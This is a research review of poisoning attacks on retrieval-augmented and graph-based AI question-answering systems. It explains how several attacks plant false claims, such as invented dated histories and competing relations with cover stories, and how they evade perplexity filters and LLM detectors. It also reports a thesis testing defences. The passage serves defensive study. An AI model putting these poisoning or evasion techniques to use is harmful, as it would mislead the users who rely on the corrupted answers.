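Chen and colleagues tested four attacks on more systems. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG target plain RAG, while GragPoison and KEPo target graphs. The table shows average success rates on three question sets. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the planted one. Global search reads summaries of whole regions of the graph, and local search starts from the entities closest to the question.

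| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GragPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 18.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 57.8% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 46.9% | 61.7% |

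All four attacks succeeded about 80% of the time against plain RAG and less often against every graph system. According to Chen and colleagues, PoisonedRAG's passages repeat the question to rank high in a search, but the repeated question yields no triples. The rest of each passage yields a few triples with weak links to the graph, so the system rarely retrieves them.

This protection comes from retrieval. No software flagged the false claims, and those that got through extraction stayed in the graph, where a differently worded question could still retrieve them.

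The size of the effect also varies. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested PoisonedRAG on Microsoft GraphRAG too in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, and the attack succeeded on 70.4% of questions on average. They built each graph from a single book or Wikipedia page, so the planted text may have had less other text to compete with.

### Attacks made for graphs

GragPoison, the attack in *GraphRAG under Fire*, adds false relations that compete with true ones. It targets relations that many questions depend on, so one false relation can affect several answers, and it adds supporting relations and a cover story. The most influential part of the cover story was the claim that the false relation is more recent. GragPoison did worse than in the original study when Chen and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description and gave it one planted text per question.

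KEPo presents the false answer as the latest in a series of dated developments that starts from a true fact. Its success depends heavily on this invented history. Against LightRAG on a set of questions about stories, KEPo succeeded 50.7% of the time with global search and 63.3% with local search, but only 29.3% and 36.6% without the history. A check for independent evidence of the supposed development would therefore target what KEPo most relies on, while a rule that prefers the newest value would help the attacker.

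KEPo did not always recover the attack success lost against graph-based retrieval. On MuSiQue with Microsoft GraphRAG's global search, it succeeded only 10.3% of the time, slightly less often than CorruptRAG.

Two other attacks change existing text instead of adding to it. *LogicPoison* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) swaps entities for others of the same type, mainly well-connected entities and those that link the steps of a question. The text stays plausible, and the swapped triples should pass any type constraint because the entity types don't change. The abstract reports that the attack got past GraphRAG's defenses and was stealthier than earlier attacks, but gives no detection rates.

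Wen and colleagues made even smaller changes in their targeted attack, using a language model to rewrite a few passages about the subject of a question. The attack succeeded on 93.1% of questions about *The Little Prince*, and on 89.5% and 91.2% of questions about two Wikipedia pages on financial crises. The average change for *The Little Prince* was 155 words out of 94,496. The paper's introduction pairs the 93.1% with a change of 48 words, which was the smallest for that book.

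One untargeted attack altered pronouns and names so that extraction software no longer recognized mentions of the same entity. Changing 60 words or fewer in a document cut the accuracy of Microsoft GraphRAG's answers from 95% to 50%, and LightRAG's from 90% to 45%. In the graph that Microsoft GraphRAG built from a page on the Russo-Ukrainian War, 56% of the original entities and 28% of the original relations remained, though the total numbers of entities and relations hardly changed. Some of that loss may be ordinary variation, since a language model can extract different triples from the same text on a second run, and the study did not compare repeated extractions from the same text. The accuracy figures are based on only 20 to 30 questions per document.

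A fact checker would find little evidence of this attack, because the altered text may contain no false statements and the damage is mostly broken links. A search for entities that look like duplicates might expose the attack, but the study did not test this.

### What the detectors looked for

| Attack | Defense | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GragPoison | Perplexity filter | AUC 0.53 in one test and 0.68 in another |
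| KEPo | Rewording the question | Attack success fell by at most 0.3 percentage points |
| KEPo | Telling the model to ignore planted commands | Fell by at most 0.2 points |
| KEPo | Scanning retrieved text for suspicious patterns | Fell by at most 0.6 points |
| Wen and colleagues, targeted | Perplexity filter | Recall 6%, precision 8% |
| Wen and colleagues, targeted | Language model that labels passages clean or poisoned | Recall 12%, precision 14% |
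| Wen and colleagues, untargeted | Perplexity filter | Recall 4%, precision 5% |
| Wen and colleagues, untargeted | Language model that labels passages clean or poisoned | Recall 10%, precision 12% |
| Wen and colleagues, untargeted | Comparing each passage's meaning with the original's | Recall 6%, precision 8% |

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so a perplexity filter catches garbled writing. Two of the three defenses against KEPo target hidden commands, which KEPo doesn't use. These results show that tests of wording and tone miss fluent falsehoods, but they provide little evidence on whether comparing claims with outside documents would catch them.

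None of these tests ran a schema constraint, a mined rule, an embedding model or a fact-checking agent on the extracted triples. The earlier evidence allows a rough guess at what such checks would have found. GragPoison and KEPo add false claims beside true ones, so a limit on the number of values could expose them where a relation can have only one value. LogicPoison and the targeted attack by Wen and colleagues alter the source text, so the graph may never contain the true triple that would contradict the false one. The consistency check of Jwa and colleagues similarly caught most false values added beside a true one but almost none that replaced it.

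For rewritten documents, comparing the text with an older copy may be a better defense than anything in the graph. Ordinary software can list every word that differs between the two versions. Someone would still have to separate the planted changes from honest edits, but 155 changed words in a book are easy to read through.

Structural detectors might also fail, as they did when Wang and colleagues filled a graph with plausible falsehoods to protect it from theft. But the team added those falsehoods directly to the graph, so the result doesn't show which falsehoods would survive extraction from text.

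### Both routes in one system

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis from November, compares a text attack and a graph attack on the same LightRAG system. The system answered questions from two UK government documents. One was a manual, and the other was a merged edition of the Approved Documents, which give guidance on meeting building regulations. LightRAG divided them into 850 passages and extracted 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations. For each question, it gave the model relevant passages and descriptions of entities and relations from the graph.

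The benchmark has 150 questions, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and a planted wrong answer for each. In October 2026, before the first attack, He registered the hypotheses and the thresholds for judging them. Both attacks used five planted documents per question. The documents for the text attack were written to rank high in a search, and those for the graph attack attached a competing claim to an entity that also appears elsewhere in the regulations. The system answered each question three times. An attack succeeded if most of the answers omitted the correct value, gave the planted one and were not refusals.

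The text attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22%) and the graph attack on 22 (15%), although the registered prediction was that the graph attack would do better. On 20 questions only the text attack succeeded, and on nine only the graph attack did. If the attacks were equally effective, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which did not meet the stricter threshold the thesis set to account for running several tests. The result is good evidence that the graph attack was not stronger here, but weak evidence that it was weaker. The graph attack produced no documents for seven questions, which count as failures for that attack. Without those questions, the text attack succeeded on 31 of 143 and the graph attack on 22.

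Counting only answers that contain the planted value understates the damage. The correct value was missing from about 61% of the answers to attacked questions with the text attack and about 51% with the graph attack.

The attacks are named for their design, not for where their false claims ended up. All the planted documents went through the same extraction software, and the text attack added 7,186 wholly planted relations to the graph, more than the graph attack's 6,416. In a later run, LightRAG searched only the passages, not the graph, and the text attack still cut correct answers on 75 attacked questions from 65 (of 71 answered) to 53 (of 75 answered). Each question was asked only once in that run, and the retrieval was different, so the result doesn't show whether the graph weakened the attack.

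### Three checks and their price

The thesis then tested three checks against the graph attack, in all eight combinations, with 72 attacked questions and 78 others. The first keeps only passages from documents that are on an approved list and have a matching digital fingerprint. The second removes relations from the graph that contradict a table of official values. The third uses a small language model to check each sentence of an answer against the documents it cites. If the model can't confirm a sentence, the check replaces the answer with advice to consult the original text.

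| Check used alone | Attack success | Attacked questions refused | Attacked questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Document origin | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Table of official values | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Citations | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |

Only the origin check helped without reducing accuracy on the questions that weren't attacked. It doubled the share of correct answers to attacked questions. The check removed the planted passages because their documents were not on the list, without judging their content.

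A separate test on a graph without planted documents narrowly supports the claim that the origin check was harmless. Accuracy did not change, and the statistical lower limit was a loss of 4.64 percentage points, just inside the five-point loss allowed in the thesis. The check lowers the rank of passages that only one of LightRAG's search methods finds, and accuracy fell by 32 points when the check used global graph search instead of local search for this comparison.

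The table of official values had no measurable effect. Its four results, alone and with the other checks, ranged from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 2.8 points, which is less than the system's normal variation between runs. The table covered about half of the questions. More importantly, the planted claims mostly changed where a rule applied, not its number. The table was therefore mostly testing a property that the falsehood had left intact, as a type constraint does when candidate B passes it. The table check also removed only relations, so the planted passages still reached the model.

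The citation check kept the attack success rate low by refusing to answer questions. The four combinations of checks that included it refused 69% to 80% of the attacked questions and lost 58 to 74 points of accuracy on questions that were not attacked. With all three checks, no attack succeeded, but the system answered only 16.7% of the attacked questions correctly, compared with 42.1% with no defense.

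The citation check withheld answers only because it could not confirm them. It never found that a source contradicted an answer. LightRAG cites whole files, so the check compared each sentence with many unrelated passages. The thesis doesn't rule out that testing each sentence against the exact passage might work much better.

He also wrote attacks for each check, but none did better than the original attack. The attacking software had one attempt at each document and got no feedback from the checks, so this is weak evidence that the defense would hold against someone who kept trying.

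### How poison and an honest amendment got in together

The origin check removed every planted passage, but five of the 216 answers to attacked questions still gave the planted value. The planted claims had reached the model through the graph's descriptions. When LightRAG builds the graph, it writes these descriptions by merging information from different documents about each entity or relation.

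In a film graph, the description of *Titanic* might begin as "a 1997 film directed by James Cameron". After reading a planted page, the software might add "and later credited to Martin Scorsese". When someone asks about the film, the origin check can drop the planted page but not the words added from it, because the description doesn't record which document contributed which words.

The thesis captured everything the model received for two questions, three times each. The planted claim appeared in the descriptions all six times and never in the passages, so in these cases it reached the model through the descriptions. Six captures are too few to show how common this was.

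He also used the same route to add a genuine 2026 amendment to one of the Approved Documents, and wrote 20 questions whose answers depend on it. The table shows how many the system answered correctly with the origin check on.

| Amendment | Correct answers (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 3 |
| In the collection but not on the approved list | 17 |
| In the collection and on the list | 16 |

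Leaving the amendment off the list did no apparent harm because, although the check removed the amendment's passages, their wording still reached the model through the descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where the thesis could trace it. The check let some poison through for the same reason.

If descriptions contained only text from approved documents, the planted claims could no longer enter through them, but the amendment would probably have no effect either until someone added it to the approved list. The thesis recommends checking documents before the software indexes them, so that text from an unapproved document never enters a description. Alternatively, the software could record a source for every statement and write descriptions only from approved sources, but this would take more storage and processing.

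### Invented amendments

The thesis also reports a test with three planted false amendment notices, each changing one value. The system repeated the false notice in all 18 answers, across two collections. In one case, the answers gave the correct stair width of 800 mm but added that a 2026 amendment had changed it to 900 mm. The scoring counted many such answers as correct because they contained the right number.

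Structure could help to catch this falsehood if the graph recorded which document set each value and when it took effect. The system could then check whether the official list contains such an amendment. LightRAG's descriptions don't store this information reliably. Even without an attack, when the collection included real amendments, the system answered one of five test questions by presenting a rule that was not yet in force as current.

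### What this experiment can settle

The experiment used one system, one answering model and two documents. Half of the attack alone added about 360 planted documents to 850 genuine passages, a far higher share than an attacker could expect in a large collection. The same person wrote the questions and analyzed the answers, though a second language model independently scored 58 of the answers and agreed on 50.

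The checks were tested only against the graph attack. A planned test against the text attack was never run, so the thesis doesn't show whether the same defenses catch one kind of attack more easily than the other. It does show which attack succeeded more often without a defense, but a weaker attack isn't necessarily easier to detect.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies tested a text detector and a triple detector on the same false claims. Such a test seems to be missing from the literature, though it would not be hard to design.

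The researchers would start with about 1,500 false claims of several kinds, including random corruptions, type-consistent ones, wrong answers from link prediction, and false updates with plausible dates. They would pair each with a true claim of the same kind that is also new to the collection. They would then write each claim into a passage, varying the style, and run the same extraction software on every passage. Finally, they would run the text detectors on the passages and the triple detectors on the extracted triples.

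The detectors would also need the same evidence. If a triple detector can search the whole graph while a text detector sees one passage at a time, a better score for the triples might only reflect the extra evidence. Each detector should run twice, once with the claim alone and once with access to the rest of the collection, as triples or as text. The difference between the two detectors' scores in each condition would measure the effect of structure.

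Claims lost in extraction should be counted separately from claims a detector catches. Suppose a text detector catches 200 of 1,000 false claims, leaving 800. Extraction loses 300 of the same claims, and a triple detector catches 210 of the remaining 700, leaving 490. The triple detector's recall is 30% of the extracted claims but 21% of all the claims. Either way, the graph ends up with far fewer falsehoods than the text, but if extraction also loses 30% of the true claims, the system will be missing answers too. A fair comparison should therefore count the true and false claims that reach the model, with both detectors set to flag the same share of true claims, such as 1%.

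In the building-regulations experiment, the two attacks differed on only 29 questions, which was too few to settle which was stronger. With ten times as many questions, a split in the same proportion would leave little doubt.

In a last stage, an attacker would revise each claim after seeing whether a detector flagged it, with the same number of attempts against the text detector and the triple detector. This would test Truta's argument directly. If attackers mainly learn from the structure what to imitate, the triple detector's recall should fall faster than the text detector's. If contradictions with stored facts are hard to avoid, it should fall more slowly, at least for claims whose true version is already in the graph.
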